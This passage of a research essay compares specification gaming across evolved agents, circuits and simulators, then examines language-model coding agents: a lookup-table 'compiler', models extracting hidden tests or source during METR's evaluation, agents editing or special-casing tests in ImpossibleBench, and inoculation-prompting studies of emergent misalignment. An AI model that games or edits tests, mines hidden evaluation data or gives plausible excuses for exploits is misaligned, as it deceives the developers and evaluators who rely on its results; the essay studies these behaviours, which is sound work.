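Even if the benchmark was flawed, the Brute could still have gamed it by doing what the ALE rewarded. By Krakovna and colleagues' definition, specification gaming requires a gap between the literal objective and the intended outcome, and that gap is a flaw in the specification. Every case of gaming therefore involves such a flaw, so finding one can't rule gaming out. Krakovna and colleagues do attribute such behaviour to a badly specified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm", but the behaviour they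 are explaining is specification gaming, so this doesn't imply that the Brute gamed nothing.

A flaw in a benchmark doesn't mean that every algorithm tested on it exploited the flaw. If the answers to an exam leak, the exam is flawed even if no student sees them, and a good student's mark may still reflect what the student knows. The Brute clearly exploited the determinism of its games. DQN learned to play in the same deterministic games, but it did about as well when it trained with sticky actions, so it probably owed little of its score to the flaw.

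Fault is harder to judge when researchers share a rule that the software doesn't enforce. Irpan places benchmarks on a spectrum from chess, Go and self-driving cars, where people accept a solution by almost any means, to small exercises such as MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A program given the physics can solve MountainCar at once, so researchers withhold that information to see whether an algorithm can manage without it. Someone who secretly used the physics would be breaking this shared rule, which is closer to cheating than to satisfying the specification literally.

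Irpan thinks most reinforcement learning benchmarks are now closer to MountainCar. If Atari had come with an understood rule against memorizing, the Brute would have broken it. But in 2015 Hausknecht and Stone were still asking whether to distinguish agents that memorize from agents that don't, so there was apparently no settled rule to break. In that case, the Brute satisfied the specification as it stood.

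Someone who sees a flawed benchmark will want to change the game, while someone who sees specification gaming will want to discount the score. Both responses make sense for the Brute, because changing the game doesn't correct scores already published.

### Who is responsible

Blaming the policy makes little sense. The policy the Brute produces is a list of joystick moves, and nothing in that list represents what the ALE's creators wanted, so the policy can't have disregarded their wishes.

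The learning algorithm is a better place to look for the cause. The Brute's creators designed it to exploit determinism, but an evolutionary algorithm produced memorizing-NEAT, the agent that Hausknecht and Stone tested. Such an algorithm tries out many networks, keeps those with high scores, and makes altered copies of them. In a game that always repeats, a network whose outputs happen to suit that one sequence of events can score as well as one that could cope with variations, so selection by score alone doesn't favor the more adaptable network. Memorization can therefore spread without anyone having planned it.

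Its counterpart, randomized-NEAT, had evolved with a little noise and tolerated it much better. This suggests that the games' determinism led to memorization more than the evolutionary method did, though a comparison of two agents is thin evidence. The Brute's memorization comes more from its algorithm, which relies on memorizing whatever game it plays and did badly even when it trained with noise.

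An algorithm can cause a result without being at fault, however, because researchers choose where to use it and what to conclude from the result. If someone entered the Brute's sequence in a comparison as the work of a new learning agent, without explaining how it worked, the moves and the score would be the same as before. The fault would lie in the report, because it would mislead readers.

How much a researcher should disclose depends on what the researcher knows or could easily find out. The Brute's creators knew from the start that it memorized, and they said so. Someone who evolves a network on deterministic games can't tell from the score whether it has memorized them, but can find out by running the finished network with noise. Hausknecht and Stone did this with an agent from Hausknecht's earlier work and reported that its scores collapsed. The Go-Explore announcement at first fell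 short of this standard because it compared scores from tests with different kinds of noise. This looks like an honest mistake, and the team published corrected tests about two weeks later, but they were responsible for checking the comparison.

The ALE's creators were responsible for the gap itself. They made every game start the same way and scored agents under the conditions in which the agents had learned. They had a good reason for wanting repeatable experiments, and by 2015 the software offered random starts as an option, so calling this negligence would be harsh. Their main responsibility was to repair the benchmark once the problem was clear.

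Some of the same researchers also worked on both the environment and the exploit. Three of the ALE's four original creators co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the fix, and some of that paper's authors had developed the Brute. The episode therefore resembles engineers stress-testing their own system more than a contestant outwitting a judge.

### What to do with the score

Anyone handling such a score can accept it, report it in a separate category, discard it, or fix the benchmark and rerun the algorithm.

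Accepting the score is right when the question is how many points a player can get from this starting position. The score can then be useful even to people who care about skill. In the deterministic version of Space Invaders, the Brute averaged 1,432 points and DQN averaged 673. A score of at least 1,432 is therefore possible there, and DQN was getting less than half of what was available.

A score belongs in a separate category when it measures something useful but different from what the scores around it measure. Lehman and colleagues applied this rule to Pitfall. They had announced that no previous learning algorithm had scored above zero, and readers pointed out two papers that seemed to contradict this. As far as Lehman and colleagues could tell, both papers had tested their agents in a purely deterministic game, so they kept their claim. They were equally strict with their own algorithm,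 Go-Explore. It had collected over 60,000 points in its deterministic first phase, but they presented the 21,000 points its networks earned with random starts as their result.

This ruling is most informative when it gives the score both with and without memorization. Irpan describes an earlier program that scored a million points in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with a human record of 266,330. Whenever it completed a level, it saved its moves and replayed them the next time the level came up. The researchers' plots showed that it scored about 25,000 without the replay. If nobody can retest an old agent, as may be the case for the networks that Braylan and colleagues evolved, the category should be based on the test conditions, not on a guess about what the agent was doing.

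Discarding a score makes sense if it would distort a comparison and nobody wants to know what it measures. For example, Go-Explore found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge in which a particular sequence of actions lets the player stay indefinitely in a treasure room where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Of 100 exploration runs, 57 completed the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed such routes before training their networks so that the bug wouldn't inflate the scores.

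They were thus willing to exploit determinism in training but not a bug in the game. A network might have learned to trigger the bug even with sticky actions, so the choice rested on their idea of what playing Montezuma's Revenge involves. They told readers about the discarded routes and published a video of one. Someone ranking agents by skill might likewise leave out the Brute's score, but deleting it from the literature would destroy evidence of what was wrong with the benchmark.

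Repairing the benchmark and rerunning the algorithm is the best choice when people still want an answer to the original question and have the resources to get it. Machado and colleagues ran DQN and SARSA(λ) on 60 games with sticky actions, training for 200 million frames per game. That is about 38 days of continuous play per game, or more than six years for a single run of all 60. Emulators are much faster than the original console, but this still takes a lot of compute, and algorithms that nobody reruns drop out of the comparison.

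Testing the finished policy with noise, as Lehman and colleagues did before retraining their networks, takes much less computation than a full rerun. It shows whether the old score depended on determinism, but not whether the algorithm could have learned to do without it. A full rerun already exists for the Brute, which scored 6,909 points in Asterix originally and 308 with sticky actions. Someone ranking learning agents in that game can use the second score without deciding whether the first was specification gaming.

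## Applying the same tests to evolved designs and other game-playing agents

Other optimizers besides the Brute have scored well by using a feature of their environment that people had overlooked or not expected to matter. They have played video games, designed circuits and moved simulated animals. The score was the only information any of them had about what its designers wanted. As with the Brute, we can ask what the score depended on, whether the result survives a change of conditions, and what task people had in mind.

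### A boat that circles for points

Most people take the goal of the boat-racing game Coast Runners to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Clark and Amodei, describes an agent they trained on this score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it averaged 20% more points than human players and scored more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

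The intended task was clearly to finish the race, since OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and assumed that the score would reflect finishing. The agent met the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, so this is specification gaming by Krakovna and colleagues' definition.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that helps an agent learn. According to OpenAI, the points were the game's own score. On OpenAI's account, the researchers made the same kind of mistake as some users of the ALE, adopting a reward that a game's makers had written for another purpose rather than designing a bad one themselves.

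OpenAI doesn't report testing the trained agent with noise, so we can only infer whether it would keep its score. This particular network may have depended on exact timing, but the strategy probably doesn't, because the targets keep coming back and a boat that misses one can try again on the next lap. The agent also came out ahead despite its fires and collisions. If OpenAI had trained it with sticky actions, circling would presumably still have scored higher than racing, whereas the Brute lost most of its score under sticky actions.

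The remedies differ too. People can't spot the Brute's memorization by watching it play, but they can easily see that the boat isn't racing. OpenAI suggests having agents imitate human players or learn from people's ratings, and thinks a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling.

### A circuit tied to its chip

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, which takes 1,800 bits to describe. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. Thompson didn't provide a clock, which would have made the task easy. Each cell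 responds within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones the circuit had to time.

The algorithm started with 50 random circuits and bred new ones from the best. To score a circuit, the equipment played ten half-second tones, five of each kind, and added up the output voltage during each:

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\, k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t \,\right|$$

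Here *i*ₜ is the total for tone *t*, *S*₁ is the set of 1 kHz tones and *S*₁₀ is the set of 10 kHz tones. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ are almost equal. Thompson needed them to correct for the measuring equipment's slightly different response to the two tones. Without the correction, a circuit that copied its input to its output earned a small score, and evolution could not progress beyond such circuits.

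Thompson also shuffled the tones into a new random order for every test, so a circuit that switched its output on a fixed schedule would have scored poorly. This ruled out the Brute's shortcut, but every circuit still ran on the same physical chip.

After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson found that all but 32 of the 100 cells could be held at a constant value without affecting that output. Some of those 32 cells had no wired path to the output. They may have influenced the rest through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, which designers of digital circuits normally try to avoid.

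The results under other conditions were mixed:

| Change of conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Any temperature in the 10 °C range that occurred during evolution | No errors |
| Chip at 43.0 °C, heated by a light bulb | Output for the 10 kHz tone briefly drops out at times |
| Chip at 23.5 °C, cooled by opening the windows | Output for the 1 kHz tone briefly jumps up at times |
| A different corner of the same chip | The best circuit's fitness falls by about 7% |
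| A different chip of the same type | Performance falls |

The last result comes from later work, since Thompson had not tried other chips in 1996. The circuit worked without error across ten degrees, and its errors just outside that range were small. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, therefore overstates the circuit's sensitivity in reporting that it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. The circuit relied on its surroundings, but its performance didn't collapse as the Brute's did.

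Whether this is a failure depends on what the circuit is for. Thompson wanted to show that evolution could freely use the physical behaviour of silicon, including behaviour that engineers exclude to keep their designs understandable, so a circuit that depended on physical quirks was close to what he was after. The same circuit would have been useless to a manufacturer who wanted to load one design onto thousands of chips, even though it met the fitness function.

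Thompson saw this problem and proposed a remedy much like training with sticky actions. Each circuit would run on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and be scored on how well it did on all of them. There was some reason to think this could work. When he moved the final population to the new corner of the chip, another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

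*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes a similar experiment, in which circuits evolved on the same type of hardware to switch on and off at a chosen frequency. They satisfied the fitness goal by aliasing, in which measurements taken too rarely make a fast signal look like a slow one. For example, an instrument that takes ten readings a second can't distinguish a signal that repeats 11 times a second from one that repeats once. The oscillators were also sensitive to temperature and to the individual chip. Using more chips might not have fixed the aliasing, because an oscillator could run identically on every chip and still only appear to have the right frequency.

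### A million points in Q\*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to maximize their scores on eight Atari games. They used a simple evolution strategy, a type of algorithm from the 1970s. In each round, the program made 798 variants of a network by adding random noise to its 1.7 million weights. Each variant played one game, and a weighted average of the 50 highest scorers became the starting point for the next round.

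In Q\*bert, the player normally changes the colour of every platform on a pyramid to reach the next level. One network completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game stayed on that level while the platforms blinked and the score rose quickly, reaching nearly a million before the time limit. Lehman and colleagues, who retell the story, put the previous record at around 24,000.

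Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks for five hours each and tested every network in 30 games, each starting with a random wait of up to 30 steps.

| Training run | Average score | Standard deviation between games |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 433,050 |
| Second | 16,673 | 6 |
| Third | 5,137 | 4,094 |

The top row averages two very different outcomes. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the network that found the bug scored low in 22 of its 30 games. Eight games near a million and 22 low ones would produce roughly the average and standard deviation in the table.

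The wait at the start was a mild disturbance. After an hour of training, the three networks scored exactly 8,000, 6,625 and 5,850 respectively in every one of their 30 games, so the wait evidently made no difference to them. But it stopped the million-point exploit from working most of the time. The network always took the action it rated highest, and the paper mentions no source of randomness after the wait, so each start probably led to one fixed game in which the exploit either worked or failed.

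This may be the precisely timed bug that Machado and colleagues mention, but they cite a personal communication for it and don't describe it. Neither team reports how well the exploit works with sticky actions, though a trick that needs exact timing would probably fail.

The million-point game is an excellent answer to "how many points can a player get in Q\*bert?", but it is much less useful for comparing algorithms. The best network from a rival evolution strategy averaged 12,775 points after the same training, so eight games make the simpler algorithm look 20 times better on average score. A table of results would be better if it reported the games with the bug separately. Chrabaszcz and colleagues were open about the bug, and they list the discovery of bugs among their contributions.

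Another of their networks found a different way to score without finishing the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the agent lost a life each time but scored enough points to gain an extra one, while Lehman and colleagues say that a known bug stopped the game from counting the lost life. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both accounts, so it is hard to know which to prefer. If the first is right, the agent gained more than it lost while staying within the rules, much like the boat in Coast Runners, but if the second is right, it exploited a programming error.

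An agent can be fragile without having found a bug. In Breakout, the best evolved network dug a tunnel through the wall and bounced the ball behind it, a strategy that people admire in other agents. From different starts, the same network quickly lost. It averaged 106 points, with a standard deviation of 158.

### Swimming on calculation errors

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks that moved their joints. Lehman and colleagues report that some of the swimmers moved at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator computed motion by Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each short time step. This works well for slow motion, but in fast motion the errors accumulate, and the creatures used these errors to gain free energy.

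A weight on a frictionless spring, which is much simpler than Sims's creatures, shows where the energy comes from. If the weight is at position *x* with velocity *v*, one step of length *h* gives

$$x' = x + hv \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x$$

where *ω* is 2π times the number of swings per second. Working out the energy before and after the step shows that it has grown by a factor of 1 + (*hω*)². In reality it would stay the same. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy over one second. A weight that swings ten times a second gains about fiftyfold. An algorithm that rewards fast swimming will therefore favour creatures that twitch.

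A disturbance such as sticky actions would probably not expose this trick. The trick doesn't depend on events repeating exactly, because a twitching creature gains energy wherever it starts and however often something knocks it off course. Changing the step length *h* is a more useful test. In the spring example, halving *h* cuts the gain from fiftyfold to about sevenfold, whereas a real swimmer's speed doesn't depend on *h* at all.

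Sims wanted creatures that could swim, and the simulator was only a stand-in for water. So the twitching creatures failed at the task he intended, although they scored well in the simulator. After he fixed this error and others, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

### Fixed patterns, unwanted and welcome

Two of the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected are closer to the Brute, because in both cases the environment repeated a pattern that the evolved design relied on.

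In the first, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were studying how neural networks learn new things without forgetting old ones. Each network was shown a series of objects and had to learn which were food and which were poison. The researchers changed the answers every generation so that evolution couldn't build them into the networks, but they always alternated food and poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. They did the opposite of whatever had last brought a reward or punishment, and so ate every other object. The researchers solved the problem by putting the objects in random order.

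In the second example, Grabowski and colleagues evolved small programs to follow a trail of nutrients. The programs could sense whether they were on the trail and when to turn, but not where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best program to take one step too many and lose points for leaving the trail. One program got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping exactly at the end.

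Lehman and colleagues classify the alternating networks as a case of misspecified objectives and the step counter as an "unexpected, yet valid" solution. But the step counter presumably worked only because the trail was always the same length, and on a longer one it would have stopped too early. The classifications differ because the researchers had different aims. Ellefsen and colleagues wanted to study learning, and their networks got perfect scores without learning anything about the objects. Grabowski and colleagues wanted programs that could follow the trail, and the step counter did this better than they had thought possible. A researcher who wanted programs that could follow any trail might well have called the step counter cheating.

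Surprising solutions can also be more robust than the ones people expect. Watson and Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook design steers smoothly towards the brighter side, but many of the evolved robots spun in loops that drifted towards the light. Looping kept working at high motor speeds, where the textbook design couldn't correct its course quickly enough. It also coped better with differences between individual robots, the kind of variation that caused problems for Thompson's circuit.

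### Speedruns composed frame by frame

People also use the Brute's technique on purpose. A tool-assisted speedrun is a list of button presses that someone composes in an emulator, usually to finish a game as fast as possible. The maker advances the game one frame at a time and, unlike the Brute, can return to a saved point to try other presses. The finished list is open-loop, though its maker watched the screen closely while composing it.

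Like the Brute's sequence, a speedrun of this kind needs a deterministic emulator. Enthusiasts sometimes play their input files on a real console through the controller port. Some games finish correctly, but others fall out of sync because the console's timing or initial memory differs slightly from the emulator's.

Tool-assisted runs aren't generally considered cheating, because the sites that collect them have published rules that allow the tools. TASVideos, the best-known archive, permits slow motion and saved states and requires submitted files to play back correctly. It labels the runs as tool-assisted, so viewers don't mistake them for unaided play.

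The million-point game of Q\*bert would also fit in such a collection, as a demonstration of what is possible on the cartridge. The trick failed from most starts, but that would no longer matter, because one successful run is enough for a recording.

### Two separate questions

The table sorts these cases by two questions. "Changed conditions" means changes that leave the intended task the same, such as a late button press, a warmer room or a more accurate calculation of the water's resistance. Moving the targets in Coast Runners would break the boat's strategy, but it doesn't count as a changed condition because it would make Coast Runners a different game.

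| | Serves the intended task | Misses the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| **Survives changed conditions** | Spinning robots that find the light | Coast Runners boat (probably) |
| **Does not survive, or does worse** | Tool-assisted speedrun; Thompson's circuit as a demonstration; step counter on its usual trail | The Brute's sequence as evidence of general ability; Q\*bert bug as evidence of skill; twitching swimmers; alternating eaters; aliasing oscillators |

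Specification gaming does not require reliance on determinism. The boat probably doesn't need an environment that repeats exactly, although nobody has published a test. The twitching swimmers' speed depended on a flaw in the simulator that would have been there whether or not events repeated.

Exploiting determinism isn't sufficient for specification gaming either. The speedrun depends on determinism as completely as the Brute's sequence does, and it achieves what its maker and audience wanted. That may be true only because the rules of speedrunning allow it, but those rules help define the intended task.

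Thompson's circuit is weaker evidence on this point because it relied on a particular chip within a particular temperature range, not on exact repetition. It does show that the same result can belong in different columns for different people. Its 1,800 bits are a success for a researcher exploring what silicon can do and a failure for a manufacturer. Both would put the circuit in the same row, which is determined by measuring it, but measurements can't determine the column because that depends on what each person wanted the circuit for.

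## Applying the same tests to language-model agents

A language model produces text, including computer code, in response to written instructions. It becomes an agent when other software lets it run commands, edit files and see the results. Developers often have agents write programs, then test the programs by running them on fixed inputs and comparing their outputs with the correct ones. An agent can pass such tests much as the Brute scored points on Atari.

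### Hard-coded answers

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a program that counts the vowels in a word. The agent can see three tests, and the developer keeps a fourth hidden. The table shows what three possible programs would return.

| Test word | Correct answer | Counts all vowels | Looks up stored answers | Counts vowels but forgets "u" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (visible) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
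| tree (visible) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| banana (visible) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| queue (hidden) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The lookup program contains the three visible words with their answers and returns zero for anything else. Like the Brute's sequence, it gets a perfect score on the fixed evaluation but is useless outside it. The program has to read each word before looking up the answer, so it isn't open-loop and is closest to the Brute in a game with several possible starts.

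The program that omits "u" also passes every visible test and fails the hidden one, but it is a real attempt at the task with a mistake. Failing a hidden test therefore shows that the visible score was misleading, but not that the program memorized anything. More hidden tests would help distinguish the two programs, because on "apple" and "river" the program with the mistake gives the right answers and the lookup program still returns zero.

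Storing answers can be legitimate. A program that gives the number of days in a month can list all twelve answers, leap years aside, because there are only twelve possible inputs.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, ran this kind of comparison on 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common file format to an entire operating system kernel. The visible tests check the required features one at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would, and add no requirements that the written task doesn't already contain. For each program *c*, the researchers calculated

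$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c)$$

where *s*ᵥₐₗ is the share of visible tests the program passes and *s*ₜₑₛₜ is the share of hidden tests. They call this difference the reward hacking gap.

The largest gap they describe between visible and hidden test results came from a task to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

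Codex had already written a real compiler of 7,900 lines in the same run, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But Codex was working inside a search program called AIDE, which keeps several versions of the code and builds on the one with the best visible score. AIDE selected the lookup table because it had the best visible score, just as the Brute returns to whichever path has earned the most points. The lookup table beat the real compiler on the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, so the two scores are hackable in the sense that Skalse and colleagues define. Showing this did not require adding a hidden coin, as it did in the Atari case.

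Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts that handled different commands didn't share information. Zhao and colleagues say this agent wasn't deliberately reward hacking, although their measure counts any positive gap between the visible and hidden scores as reward hacking. The gap is a good measure of how far the visible score overstates a program's quality, but a large gap may come from the equivalent of forgetting "u". Only the lookup table is a close counterpart of the Brute's sequence.

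### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, a decision about how to treat exploits changed the main result of an evaluation by a factor of more than twenty. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR usually summarizes its results with the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people from a few minutes to a day.

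METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or by using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one example, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

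A disallowed strategy breaks a rule that the model could read, but whether something is a bug depends on what the designers meant the environment to do. The Brute's play probably wouldn't count as cheating under either part of this definition, since the ALE's determinism was not a bug and no rule prohibited relying on it.

METR reported what happens to the time horizon under three ways of scoring the cheating runs.

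| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An example with invented numbers helps show why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths and cheats more on the longer ones.

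| Length of task | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 6 | 2 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to 50% at a task length between 4 and 16 hours. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, it falls to 50% at 16 hours, but only four runs support that figure. If cheating counts as success, the rate is still 80% on the longest tasks, so the evaluator has to guess the task length at which it would fall to 50%. Discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs similarly left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the figure of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. The Decoder reports that only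 five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The counting rule also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for which The Decoder gives an earlier result of at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol falls below that figure if cheating counts as failure and above it under the other two rules, but the confidence intervals are too wide to show which model did better.

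None of the rules shows how long a task the model can complete without cheating, which is what METR wanted to know. A cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it would be fair if models cheated at random, but not if they cheat mainly on tasks they would otherwise fail. The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, as Machado and colleagues did for Atari by adding sticky actions.

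METR instead judged the model's capability from the long-term trend and from benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its best competitors on software and research tasks. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a horizon of 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

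### Telling the agent what the task is

The Brute could not represent what the ALE's designers wanted, but people can write what they want into a language model's instructions. An exploit may then go against something the agent has read, and sometimes something it has written.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested what agents do when the score conflicts with the stated wish. They took 103 short programming problems and 349 repair tasks in larger, real codebases from existing benchmarks, and had a language model change the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, the model changed one expected answer, so if the correct answer to a sum was 4, the test might require 5. In the "conflicting" version, the model kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so the same sum had to equal both 4 and 5.

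The instructions gave the written task priority over the tests. A program that did what the task described would fail the altered tests, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating. For the repair jobs, they checked that both the known correct solution and the unchanged code failed the altered tests. They threw out 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because either passed. They couldn't make the same check for the short problems because they had no standard solutions for them.

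Some agents edited the tests, which their instructions prohibited. Others wrote programs that recognized a particular test and returned whatever it required, much like the stored list of vowel counts. Agents also used subtler methods, such as making a program give a different answer the second time it received the same input.

The table shows how often GPT-5, the best-performing model in the study, cheated. Under the strict instructions, a model that found a faulty test was supposed to stop and explain the problem instead of writing code to pass the test.

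| Task | Version | Instructions | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | One-off | Strict | 2.9% |
| Short problems | Conflicting | Looser | 92% |
| Short problems | Conflicting | Strict | 1% |
| Repair jobs | One-off | Strict | 76% |
| Repair jobs | Conflicting | Looser | 66% |
| Repair jobs | Conflicting | Strict | 54% |
| Repair jobs | Conflicting | Strict, with an option to hand the task back | 9% |

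Clearer instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the short problems. They were less effective for o3, another OpenAI model, whose cheating rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the repair tasks, they made little difference. GPT-5 still cheated more than half the time, and Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell only from 55% to 50%.

A high pass rate under the looser instructions isn't clear evidence that a model disregarded what people wanted. The loosest version required the model to follow the written task and pass all the tests. No program could do both, so a model that passed the tests had obeyed half of its instructions, a defense that the strict version rules out.

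Even then, a model may not have noticed the contradiction. One repair job was to stop a database tool from using outdated names for its settings, but the altered test required an old name to take priority over the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 made the test pass and said it was maintaining backward compatibility (keeping old programs working). Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had made up a justification or misunderstood the task. The same doubt applies to GPT-5's 76% on the one-off repair jobs, since a single wrong answer in a large project is easier to miss than two contradictory tests.

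The researchers' claim that any pass proves a shortcut also needs a small qualification. When they hid the tests from the agents, the cheating rate fell to nearly zero, and most of the few programs that still passed seemed to do so by accommodating a wide range of possible tests.

What a model writes while it works is further evidence of what it knew. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check or working out the answer from nearby data. Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% across the models. In 72% of the episodes with an exploit, the model had written out a reason for it, and Thaman thinks models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. These statements show that many exploits weren't accidents. But a model that thinks a shortcut is legitimate hasn't admitted to going against anyone's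 wishes, and its written reasons may not accurately explain why it acted.

The results seem to conflict on whether more capable models exploit tests more. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, while Zhao and colleagues found that they had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores. The difference may come from the tasks. An honest program could pass every test in *SpecBench*, so more capable models had less need of shortcuts. *ImpossibleBench* had no honest way to pass, so greater ability could raise the pass rate only by making an agent better at cheating. Thaman's results fit this explanation, since models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

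### Permission to hack

If an exploit is objectionable because it goes against what people want, then asking for it should remove the objection. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the training instructions ask for a program that passes the provided test but fails on most other inputs. The stored list of vowel counts then satisfies both the literal objective and the intended outcome, so producing it isn't specification gaming.

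Such instructions are meant to change what the model learns from the exploit. Researchers had found that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this also happens when models learn through reinforcement learning to exploit loopholes in programming tasks. Telling the model during training that the exploits were acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still used the exploits.

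In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, based on *ImpossibleBench*, and gave the model hints about how to get past the tests. In some training runs, they told the model that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. As a control, they trained models on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed.

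They then tested for misbehaviour outside programming. An automated examiner held conversations with each model, and a second model rated the conversations for eight kinds of fault, such as deceiving the user or helping with clearly harmful requests. Two further tests gave the model a chance to benefit by blackmailing someone or by framing a colleague. The overall score is the average of these ten measures, and a higher score means worse behaviour.

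Without the added instruction, the five models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than models that hadn't learned to hack. Models given the instruction still hacked, but they scored very similarly to models that never had. What the models read about the exploit therefore affected what they learned, as well as how an observer should classify the exploit.

Permission helped only if the model had it while learning the exploit. Jose and Stastny also tried giving it beforehand, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents, such as news articles, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. But when it learned to hack without the added instruction, its scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than those of every model that had received no permission.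 Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened a link the model already made between hacking and misbehaviour. The documents had also raised the score somewhat before any hacking, mainly on the blackmail test, though leaving that test out didn't change the overall pattern.

This makes it risky to rely on what a model says about its own attitudes. When asked directly, the model approved of reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but it didn't later behave as though exploits were harmless. However, the result comes from one model and one set of problems, with only four or five training runs per condition, and a different or larger collection of documents might have worked.

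Other results on inoculation prompting are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models used an exploit nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it. But Jose and Stastny mention that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in an earlier replication of the Anthropic experiment. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reports that effective instructions can be hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

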